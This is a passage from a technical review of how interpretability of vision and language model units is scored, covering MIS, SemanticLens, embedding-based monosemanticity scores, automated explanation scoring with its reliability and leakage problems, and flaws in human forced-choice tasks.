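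The survey also found that wider layers, which have more units, tend to score higher. The superposition hypothesis predicts this, because fewer features have to share units in a wide layer. The comparison uses averages for five groups of layers, which hide how much individual layers vary, and the researchers warn that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to judge large networks by average scores alone. The researchers ran the same images through pairs of independently trained models and looked for pairs of units, one from each model, whose activations were each other's closest match. In vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6,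 a network with ten times as many units would have about four times as many matched ones, so their share would fall to about 40% of what it was. They report that the matched units also became more selective and more monosemantic as models grew, while the other units lagged behind. If so, a larger network could have many more interpretable units than a small one and still have a lower average score.

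The MIS has also been used to compare sparse autoencoders, because human comparisons between designs had been inconclusive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between an ordinary design and the newer Gated one. In a layer of GoogLeNet whose units already averaged 0.91, neither design clearly helped. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, a dictionary with ten times as many directions as the layer had units raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. Making directions monosemantic can cause such a rise, as the example with cats and cars shows, but a high score alone doesn't show that the directions are monosemantic.

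### Clarity and polysemanticity

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) measures the two properties separately. SemanticLens takes the images that most activate a unit and crops each one to the part that mattered most for the activation. It then embeds the crops with a model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CLIP's embeddings reflect what an image is about as well as how it looks, so a user can also type "watermark" and find units whose images are closest to the word.

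The system's measure of clarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of a unit's images. This is the same idea as the Interpretability Index, with a different judge of similarity. To measure polysemanticity, a standard clustering program splits the images into two groups and adds up the embeddings in each. If the two sums are a and b, the score is

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(a, b)

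For a unit that responds to cats and cars, the cosine might be 0.2, giving a polysemanticity of 0.8. For dog heads facing left and right, it might be 0.95, giving 0.05. Dog faces and rugs would presumably score somewhere in between. The score measures how different the two groups of images are. It can't count features, because the program always makes two groups, even if the images show only one thing. Someone still has to decide how high the score must be before a unit counts as polysemantic.

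Dreyer and colleagues tested their measures on more than 218 crowd workers, with a separate study for each measure, and report correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. More recent and capable versions of CLIP agreed better with people. In one task, participants had to pick the odd one out from the images for three concepts, and the computed measures often did better than the participants. The researchers suggest that computed measures may sometimes be more reliable than people, but point out that crowd workers often hurry to maximise their pay, so careful participants might have done better.

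SemanticLens and the MIS lead to opposite conclusions about whether more training makes units clearer. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found clearer units in the one that was more extensively trained and more accurate. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks also usually scored worse. In the MIS survey, by contrast, scores fell during training and were lower for more accurate models.

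Both results could be correct, because the two studies measured different things. Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the layer just before the output, where more training can make units specific to a single class, while the MIS survey averaged over almost all layers. They also used a different standard of similarity. One of their examples is the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The ResNet-50 with less training has a mop-like concept that it uses to recognise both Komondors and mops, while the one with more training has a concept only for Komondors. The second concept may well get a higher score based on meaning, because a dog and a mop have little to do with each other. There is less reason to expect this from a score based on appearance, and Karl, who named a unit "fur" because it covered both dogs and rugs, would probably say that the mop-like concept was one clear feature.

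### The embedding behind the score

Mateusz Pach and colleagues proposed another score of this kind in 2025, the MonoSemanticity score, for directions from sparse autoencoders. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) describe it as a weighted average of the cosine similarity between images that activate the direction, and show that the score depends heavily on which model supplies the embeddings.

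The MonoSemanticity score depends on which model computes it, because some models place all images close together. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between the embeddings of different images, whatever the images showed. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, another model trained on images and text, and only 0.07 for DINOv3, which learned from images alone. When they scored the same directions with each model, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

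If b is the average similarity of unrelated images, rescaling a score s as (s − b)/(1 − b) helps correct for that baseline, just as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between raters who accept nearly every unit. With CLIP, where b is 0.52, a score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.17. With DINOv3, where b is 0.07, a score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.07)/0.93 = 0.25, so the lower original score is the better one after rescaling. The MIS is less affected by the baseline because it uses differences between similarities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every similarity.

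Filus and Pokuciński propose to do without a separate embedding model. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, uses the sparse autoencoder itself. For each image, they list the directions that are more active than their own average during training. If Bᵢ and Bⱼ are the lists for two images that both activate direction k, the similarity of the images is

|Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / |Bᵢ ∪ Bⱼ|

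which is the IoU of the two lists. The score of direction k is the average over many such pairs. Suppose k stands for bird wings. One photograph also activates directions for beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates those for beaks, feathers and branches. They share three directions out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. If k responded to cats and cars, a cat photograph with whiskers and a sofa might share nothing with a car photograph with wheels and a road except k, which would give 1/5, or 0.2.

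For dictionaries trained on DINOv3, the new Tversky score had a correlation above 0.75 with the MonoSemanticity score in 16 of 18 cases. When the two scores disagreed, Filus and Pokuciński looked at the images. The top images for one direction showed islands and musical instruments, and those for another showed animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score was 0.12 for the first direction and 0.05 for the second, while the MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both and slightly higher for the second. The Tversky score seems the better guide here, but the researchers judged this by eye and didn't compare the score with human ratings.

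The score also depends on what else is in the dictionary. Suppose two photographs of dogs activate the same three directions, for dogs, coats and grass, so their similarity is 1. If a larger dictionary has separate directions for curly and smooth coats, the photographs may share only two of four directions, and their similarity falls to 0.5. The score for "dog" would drop even though the direction still responded to the same images. A direction for the colour red would score low in any dictionary, since tomatoes, fire engines and telephone boxes have little else in common.

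A different problem arises if a model is scored using its own embeddings. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the MIS to language models by comparing words instead of images. To avoid circularity, it takes the similarities from the embeddings of GPT-2 small. This works for two of the three models it studies, but the third is GPT-2 small itself. A neuron there might look coherent because it groups words the way the model does, whether or not a person would. Vision models have a milder version of this problem, because DreamSim is partly built from CLIP, and some of the networks that researchers have scored with it learned from captions in the same way as CLIP.

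### Asking a model for a verdict

A similarity score doesn't show what the images have in common. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images in words, might provide both a score and a description. A researcher could show it a unit's top images and ask whether they have a single theme, as earlier researchers asked crowd workers.

The model's answer would depend on how many images it is shown. Suppose 90% of the images that excite a unit show dogs, and the model calls a unit monosemantic only if every image fits the theme. If images are drawn at random from these, the unit passes 39% of the time with nine images, 12% with 20, and almost never with 50. If the model instead requires only 80% of the images to fit, adding images raises the pass rate, from 77% with nine to 96% with 20. When the model answers only "yes" or "no", the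 researcher has to guess which rule it applied. Further images from lower in the ranking would also excite the unit less, so the answer would cover a wider part of the unit's activation range.

The reported share of monosemantic units is hard to interpret without knowing how many images were judged, which part of the activation range they came from and what rule was used for exceptions. Human raters of SoLU neurons disagreed even with such a rule. A model may be more consistent, but checking whether its judgements are right requires comparing them with those of careful human raters on the same images.

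### Features whose images look different

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their clarity score is low for very abstract concepts, whose images may at first seem unrelated. A unit that responds to things in pairs, for example, might have top images of cherries, twins and a pair of boots. Almost no measure of visual similarity would give these images a high score, but a person who noticed the pattern could correctly predict that two bicycles would excite the unit more than one. The opposite error is also possible, because photographs of a bird on a branch will all be very similar but don't show whether the bird or the branch excites the unit.

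Comparing the MIS with the forced-choice task can reveal the first error only if the sample includes such units and the participants notice the pattern. The comparison can't reveal the second error, because people can choose correctly for the wrong reason. Someone would have to test the unit on separate images of a bird in flight and an empty branch to catch that error.

These errors would matter more if researchers began to train networks for high scores. Dreyer and colleagues already use their measures to compare training methods. They found that a penalty on activations improved every measure, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the units of one network clearer but also more redundant. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that others will find a version of the MIS that a network can be trained to increase, but warn that this could produce networks that score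 very well while their inner workings remain obscure. A network can already score highly after little training, since their own ResNet-50 had its highest average after one epoch, before it had gained most of its accuracy.

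## 2022 to 2026: written explanations and the scores given to them

A similarity score can show that a unit's images are alike, but not how they are alike. A written description such as "dog faces" or "fur", which researchers call an explanation, is a claim about the unit that anyone can test on images its writer never saw. From 2022, researchers increasingly used models to write explanations, and soon also to test them, in order to cover far more units than people could look at.

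### Choosing a word with CLIP

Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced CLIP-Dissect in 2022. Network Dissection needed images in which people had outlined every concept, but CLIP-Dissect needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. It uses the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a word and an image to estimate how well the word fits the image. It then labels a unit with the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations.

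For the unit with the dog faces and rugs, the numbers might look like this:

| Image | Unit's activation | CLIP similarity to "dog" | CLIP similarity to "fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 9 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rug | 7 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Sheep | 6 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Soup | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

"Fur" follows the activations more closely, so Karl's label would score higher. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the matching score as a variant of weighted pointwise mutual information. MILAN uses the same kind of formula to penalise descriptions that would suit almost any unit.

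Adding a word to the list takes almost no work, because nobody has to annotate images for it. But the method always returns the best word on the list, even if every word fits badly, and it depends on how well CLIP represents the words' meanings, so its output is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

### Predicting activations from an explanation

In the best-known test, in 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and then to check the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then received the explanation with a passage and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token (a word or part of a word). This is called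 simulation scoring, because the model simulates the neuron from its description.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations aₜ and the predicted ones pₜ over all tokens:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if they are no help. Suppose a neuron's activations on "The wide river bank flooded" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. An explanation such as "rivers" might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.97. With "river banks", the model might put the 10 on "bank" instead, and the score would be −0.32, although the explanation is only one word out.

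Paulo and colleagues proposed detection, a test that is less strict and needs less computation. They point out that a direction from a sparse autoencoder is inactive in nearly all passages, so an explanation should above all help distinguish active passages from inactive ones. In their pipeline, one language model, the explainer, reads 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens emphasised, and writes an explanation. Another, the scorer, reads the explanation and a mixture of active and inactive passages, and labels each passage 1 for active or 0 for inactive. Both explanations of the river neuron would pass this test for this passage.

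Later studies summarise the answers in different ways. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use AUC, while Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, defines the score as balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. A scorer that accepts every passage therefore gets 50%, however many are active.

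Paulo and colleagues also proposed fuzzing, in which some tokens in each passage are marked and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right words, while detection tests whether it identifies the right passages.

The passages shown to the explainer affect what it writes. Paulo and colleagues found that the most strongly activating passages often led to concise explanations that failed for weaker activations, while passages from every tenth of the activation range could lead to explanations too broad to be useful. Ruth and Karl differed in much the same way when Ruth named a unit after its peak and Karl scrolled down to the doormats.

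### Dalmatians and animals

Both tests include inputs that may leave the unit inactive. Many evaluations of image explanations, including the test of Network Dissection's labels, are too lenient because they show people only a unit's top images.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images. Of these, 2,000 show animals, including 100 dalmatians, and 50 of the dalmatians are puppies. A unit fires on all the dalmatians and on nothing else.

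| Label | Unit's images that fit the label | Label's images that excite the unit | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatian" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Animal" | 100% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "Dalmatian puppy" | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Someone who sees nine dalmatians and the label "animal" can only answer that the label fits. But the label describes the unit poorly, because 1,900 of the 2,000 animals, such as cats and horses, do not activate it.

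This unit responds equally to all dalmatians and to nothing else, whereas the earlier unit's response declined gradually from dalmatians to other furry animals. The explanation "animal" is therefore too broad, and a good measure should give it a low score.

### Eighteen measures and two tests

Oikarinen and colleagues put all the measures into one form to compare them. For each unit, a list a holds the unit's activations and a list c records how far the concept is present, with one entry per input in each list. Every measure is then a formula s(a, c). Network Dissection takes c from human annotations of pixels and uses IoU as the formula. Simulation scoring takes c from a language model's predictions for tokens and uses correlation. They fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme, which lets researchers question the formula, the source of c, the level of detail and the dataset separately.

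The two tests that IoU passed work by damaging c. Deleting half of a good label's entries at random makes it too narrow, and adding as many wrong entries as there were right ones makes it too broad. The researchers counted how often the damage lowered the score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for real units in vision and language models:

| Measure | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when wrong labels were added |
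|---|---|---|
| Recall (unit's images that fit the label) | 99% | 0% |
| Precision (label's images that excite the unit) | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

A measure passed if it reached 90% in both tests, for real units and for ideal ones that matched a concept perfectly. Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) passed. CLIP-Dissect's matching score was borderline, passing with some settings and failing with others.

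When people approve a label by looking at a unit's top images, they are in effect measuring recall, which fails because applying the label to more images can never lower it. Most other scores that fail do so because the unit rarely fires. Suppose a unit fires on 5 of 10,000 images, and a label covers those five and five others. The label is wrong half the time it applies, but its accuracy is 0.9995 because nearly all the images have neither the label nor an effect on the unit. IoU ignores those images and drops to 0.5, as it would if the unit fired on 500 images and the label covered those and 500 others. This weakness matters most for directions from a sparse autoencoder, which are rarely active by design.

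Even a good formula can give misleading scores if the inputs are poorly sampled. To save money, simulation scoring usually takes half its passages from the strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs of each kind. Suppose a label covers the 100 dalmatians and 100 other spotted animals. A random sample of 25 images has a 78% chance of containing none of those others, and the label then looks perfect. The sample would usually show that "animal" is too broad, since about five of the 25 images would be of other kinds of animal. This sampling therefore detects gross errors but misses labels that are moderately too broad.

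The opposite problem arises when researchers test a label by generating pictures of the concept and checking whether they excite the unit. Fifty generated images of dalmatian puppies may all excite a unit labelled "dalmatian puppy", but without images of adult dalmatians, researchers can't tell whether the label is too narrow.

Randomly altering an explanation only crudely imitates a bad one, because people do not write "dalmatian or one of 100 arbitrary images". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the second test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. They also used units whose function they already knew, such as those in a network's last layer, to check whether each measure scored correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation averaged only 0.66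 when it was calculated from top and random inputs. These results support correlation over all inputs as the best choice, though units in hidden layers may have no exact name, and nobody can run the same check on those.

### Asking a crowd about the right images

Even a good formula needs a trustworthy list c, and if people supply it, they have to be asked about every image. Asking three workers about each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 for one explanation of one unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the correlation from far fewer answers.

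Drawing images at random doesn't work for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a certain lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none, and the correlation can't be calculated at all. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. The chance of drawing image x is roughly proportional to

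| a′(x) × c′(x) |

where a′ is the unit's activation and c′ a rough estimate of whether the concept is present, both measured as distances from their averages. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, as CLIP does. Most of the chosen images excite the unit and probably show the concept. An image that is 100 times as likely to be drawn as it would be at random then counts for a hundredth as much, so the selection doesn't bias the result. This gave the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the answers.

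The second saving came from how the researchers combined workers' answers. Their method accounts for how rare the concept is by starting from a probability that the image shows it. They tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability, instead of 1% for every image. If SigLIP's estimate for a lizard is 50%, one yes from a worker raises it to 87%, and no further answers may be needed. This cut the number of answers by another factor of about five.

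With both savings, evaluating each explanation took 90 images, each seen by two workers, and cost $0.72. The study covered five methods of explanation and 100 units in each of two networks, so it evaluated 1,000 explanations for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The researchers expected a typical error of 12% to 16% in each correlation, based on a trial of five units with clear concepts.

The table gives the average correlations. "Flat" means the calculation started from 1% for every image, and "SigLIP" means it started from SigLIP's estimates.

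| Method | ResNet-50, flat | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Vision transformer, flat | Vision transformer, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat", but in this comparison it was limited to one concept. INVERT chooses a label from the dataset's classes. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to write the explanation, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test possible explanations. Overall, Linear Explanations ranked first and CLIP-Dissect second, with the other three close together.

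Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the two methods based on large language models did no better. They suggest that these methods produce overly specific explanations because they use only the strongest activations, whereas Linear Explanations fits the whole range. The quality of the language-model explanations also varied more from unit to unit.

The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than the ranking suggests. The version in the study learned from SigLIP, the same model that helped to choose the images and, in two columns, to interpret the answers. In the flat columns it leads the runner-up by only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 on each average, so for either network alone the lead could be due to chance. Oikarinen and Weng had also developed the top two methods, although they had helped to develop Describe-and-Dissect too.

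All the correlations are low, and even the highest, 0.238, means the best explanations account for only about 6% of the variation in a typical unit's activation. Part of the shortfall comes from workers' errors, and part from using one phrase to describe a unit that may respond to several things. In an automatic version of the test on the vision transformer, using about two concepts per unit instead of one raised the score of Linear Explanations from 0.30 to 0.35.

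### The same directions, scored again

Researchers now compare sparse autoencoders for language models mainly by their automatic scores. If one design gets a higher average than another, they tend to conclude that its directions are easier to interpret. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are reliable, that is, stable enough for such comparisons, but left open whether they are valid.

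They took directions from sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 directions in each experiment. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time, using four collections of text, from general web pages to computer code; five random draws of the passages shown to the explainer; two explainers; and three paraphrases of each explanation. For comparison, they also scored three designs of sparse autoencoder. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

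The table shows how much of the variation in scores they attribute to each part.

| Source of variation | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| Random draw | 50% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Design of autoencoder | 2% | 3% | 1% | 15% |

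(Some figures in the paper's text differ, such as 59% for the draw in the first column, but the design's share is small there too.) The columns add up to about 100% without any share for differences between directions, so they seem to divide only the variation from these five sources.

Some of the variation between collections of text is justified, because a direction for programming terms should behave differently on an encyclopaedia and on code. Variation caused by the random draw is not justified in this way. For one direction, five draws led to nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Scores can therefore differ even when explanations agree, so checking the explanations alone is not enough.

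The researchers also calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation due to stable differences between directions:

ICC = variation between directions / (variation between directions + variation within them)

This measure is close to 1 if each direction keeps its score when the procedure changes. Here, values below 0.5 count as poor. For simulation, it was 0.86 or higher across paraphrases but about zero across draws. For detection, it was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus across draws. For both scoring methods, the top ten directions in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists would. A researcher who uses these scores to pick the ten most interpretable directions for further study may largely be picking at random.

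Two details suggest that simulation may be more stable elsewhere. The average simulation score for Pythia was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. Independent chance variation across the 239 directions would have shifted the average by only about 0.02, so something must have affected whole draws at once. The published prompt also has the scorer give one number per passage instead of one per token, and a correlation over a few passages is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

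The low figure for detection needs a different caution, because most directions in the draws for Pythia scored close to 0.62, so even small errors could change their order. The intraclass correlation, like Cohen's kappa, is low when the items being judged hardly differ.

These doubts do not change the main conclusion that a difference between two designs means little if each was scored once, on different text or with a different draw. The study's largest difference between designs, found with simulation scoring on Pythia, was small to medium, and it almost disappeared when the same two designs were scored by fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how far the scores agree, which takes little compute compared with training the autoencoder.

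### Right answers without the explanation

A score can be stable even if it does not depend on the explanation. In October 2026, Chen examined whether the test items reveal the answers. He collected 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 directions in GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and their scores.

The active passages in these runs were 17 tokens long and cropped around the strongest activation, which was on the ninth token 91% of the time. The ninth token was therefore almost always marked in active passages and almost never in inactive ones. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the explanation or the text, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read both.

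The runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code, and he had to infer which version of the code produced the runs. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969, and it doesn't depend on that part of the reconstruction.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's published data list the five most strongly activating passages for each neuron first. Chen predicted "active" for every token in those five and "inactive" for every token in the rest. Across 400 neurons, this gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it was not given the order of the passages. But the comparison shows how much of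 the score depends on telling active passages from inactive ones, without knowing which tokens matter.

Chen cut new passages of 64 tokens for 49 directions, with the strongest activation at a random place, to remove the clue about position. The best fixed position then scored only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among a fixed list of answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the directions. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models must have used the explanations.

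Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation, and if it falls to the level of those rules or lower when the explanations are shuffled. The first condition seems too strict when the scorer has no access to the clue. On OpenAI's data, Jev scored 0.197, below the order rule's 0.227, but shuffling the explanations reduced its score to 0.017, so it was clearly using them. The rule's score is still worth reporting because it shows that 0.197 is not impressive on those passages.

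It is also unclear how much harm the clues have done. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's cropped passages than on the new ones for 44 of 49 directions, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. The directions ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A criterion that Chen had fixed in advance did not show that the clue distorted the ranking. But when he tried the criterion on artificial rankings, it reliably detected distortion only if the clue accounted for most of the score, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

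There is better evidence that a scorer can learn the clues. Chen trained a small model on the cropped passages to predict which tokens would be active. A version trained without explanations reached 83% of the full model's score. On the new passages, the full model's score fell by 63%. Researchers who train small scorers on stored examples may therefore be teaching them mainly how the examples were cut.

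### What a low score can mean

An explanation may get a low score because the unit responds to several unrelated things and no short phrase would fit, because the explainer missed a phrase that does fit, or because the scorer misapplied a good one. In Chen's study, three scorers received the same explanations of the same 400 neurons with the same passages. The average score was 0.125 from the open model, 0.160 from GPT-4 and 0.197 from Jev.

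The score therefore depends on the unit, the explanation, the explainer, the scorer and the inputs used in the test. A high score in a sound test shows that at least one phrase predicts when the unit is active, whereas a low score shows only that this phrase failed with this scorer, and a better explainer might find one that works. Average scores for whole networks or dictionaries have the same limitation, since a network may score badly because its units respond to things that the explainer cannot describe well.

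Researchers can learn more by changing one part of the test at a time. To settle the dispute between Ruth and Karl, they could score "dog face" and "fur" for the same unit, using the same images and scorer. Even then, the scorer's errors can change which label scores higher. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images show fur, 300 of these show dog faces, and the unit fires on exactly those 500. With a perfect scorer, "fur" gets a correlation of 1 and "dog face" gets 0.77. But if the scorer recognises dog faces perfectly and is wrong about fur in 10% of images, "fur" drops to 0.50 and Ruth's label scores higher, although Karl's is correct. Before comparing the labels, the researchers would have to check the scorer's answers for both against careful human labels.

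## 2024 to 2026: a flaw in the forced-choice task and tests that avoid it

Researchers eventually have to check automated scores against human results, so a flaw in the human task affects the scores too. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), for example, predicts how well people do on the forced-choice task. In 2024, a group led by Julien Colin used this task for a new comparison and noticed that people could sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit.

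### Single units and learned directions

By then many researchers had moved from single units to learned directions, expecting people to find the directions easier to understand. The rotation test of 2017 had shown only that units match concepts better than random mixtures do. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with well-chosen mixtures than with single units.

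They started from 80 units in a ResNet-50, nearly the same ones that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested in 2023. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that excited it most and recorded the activations of the whole layer. A method called CRAFT then approximated these activations as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where each row of A holds the layer's activations for one photograph, D holds ten directions, and Z records how much of each direction each photograph contains. No number in Z or D may be negative, so directions can add to one another but never cancel out. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. If 200 of these showed cats and 100 showed cars, the method might find separate directions for cats and cars, and the researchers would keep the one for cats.

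Each participant did 40 trials, either all with units or all with directions. The first experiment used the standard task. In the second, the least activating images showed, as far as possible, the same kinds of thing as the most activating ones. The third did the same but also replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with synthetic images. The researchers recruited 560 people for the three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

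| Experiment | Units | Directions | Gap in the deepest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 8.2 points |
| Matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 17.1 points |
| Matched subjects, some synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% | 18.9 points |

People did better with directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew with depth in each, although the difference was only just significant in the standard task (p = 0.04). *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, where single units were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most.

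The size of the advantage depends on how the researchers chose which direction to keep. When they kept the direction that was most often the strongest across all 2,900 photographs collected for a unit, instead of only the top 300, people scored 81%, which was not significantly better than their score for units (p = 0.16). The researchers chose between the two rules after running both, so the figures in the table may somewhat overstate the advantage of directions.

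A direction may also be easier to understand than a unit because it covers only part of what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to cats and cars, someone who understands the cat direction still can't explain why the unit fires for cars. To replace the unit with directions, a researcher would have to understand all the directions that contribute to it, and the experiment tested only one of the ten directions.

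Colin and colleagues also measured how much the network relies on each unit or direction by setting its activation to zero and recording how far the network's score for its answer fell. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a unit, except in the earliest layers. But a direction usually combines many units, so removing it can change more of the layer. A fairer test would compare removals that change the layer by the same amount.

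### Ruling out the wrong answer

In 2020, some participants said they had recognised the photograph that did not excite the unit and chosen the other one. Colin and colleagues show a trial from 2024 in which this is easy. It is obvious from the least activating images that the unit does not detect monkeys, but it is hard to say what the most activating images have in common. A participant who sees a monkey in one of the two query photographs can pick the other.

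They matched the subjects of the images to block this shortcut. For each set of strongly activating images, they searched the 400 least activating photographs for ones with the same ImageNet labels, and moved to broader categories if they found too few. This can't always work, because a unit that responds to fish scales, for example, may have no fish among its 400 least activating photographs. The researchers thought they had only partly succeeded, and the advantage of directions was not significantly larger with matching than without it (p = 0.13). They also stopped calling the score a measure of interpretability and described it as visual coherence, a loose proxy.

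In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how well people could do the task by elimination alone. They used the 2023 task for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, but replaced the most activating reference images with photographs ranked around 25,000 out of 50,000 by activation. These photographs give little or no information about what activates the unit. Participants still saw the least activating images, and would have scored 50% if those images had not helped either.

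They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above 50%. In 2020, people who saw no reference images had scored close to 50%, so the clue probably comes from the least activating images rather than from the query photographs.

The difference between the two networks matters more than the fact that both beat chance. If elimination raised scores equally for every unit, raw scores would be too high but would still rank networks correctly. But elimination works better for some units than for others. If the photographs that excite a unit least all show corn, another photograph of corn is easy to reject, but elimination is harder when they show a mix of subjects. Researchers have measured this baseline for only two of the nine networks in the 2023 study. People could therefore have understood the units in some networks better than in others,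 even though they scored about 80% on all nine.

### Two corrections and two rankings

In 2023, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 (26.4 if calculated from the rounded figures), which reverses the ranking. They use the reversal to show that uncorrected scores can mislead.

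Subtracting the baseline also has a weakness, because a network with a high baseline has less room for improvement. Suppose people score 90% on one network by elimination and 100% with the proper images, while on another network they go from 50% to 65%. The gain is 10 points for the first network and 15 for the second, even though people answered every question about the first correctly.

One alternative is to divide the gain by the room that was left. This is the earlier correction for guessing, with the elimination baseline b in place of 50%:

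k = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is people's accuracy, and k estimates how often they recognised what excites the unit.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline from elimination | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The two networks now nearly tie, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead. Even the reversal from subtracting the baselines is uncertain. The baseline's 95% confidence interval is 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50's gain could be as high as 24.9 points and ViT-B/32's as low as 24.1, before allowing for any error in their respective scores of 83% and 80%.

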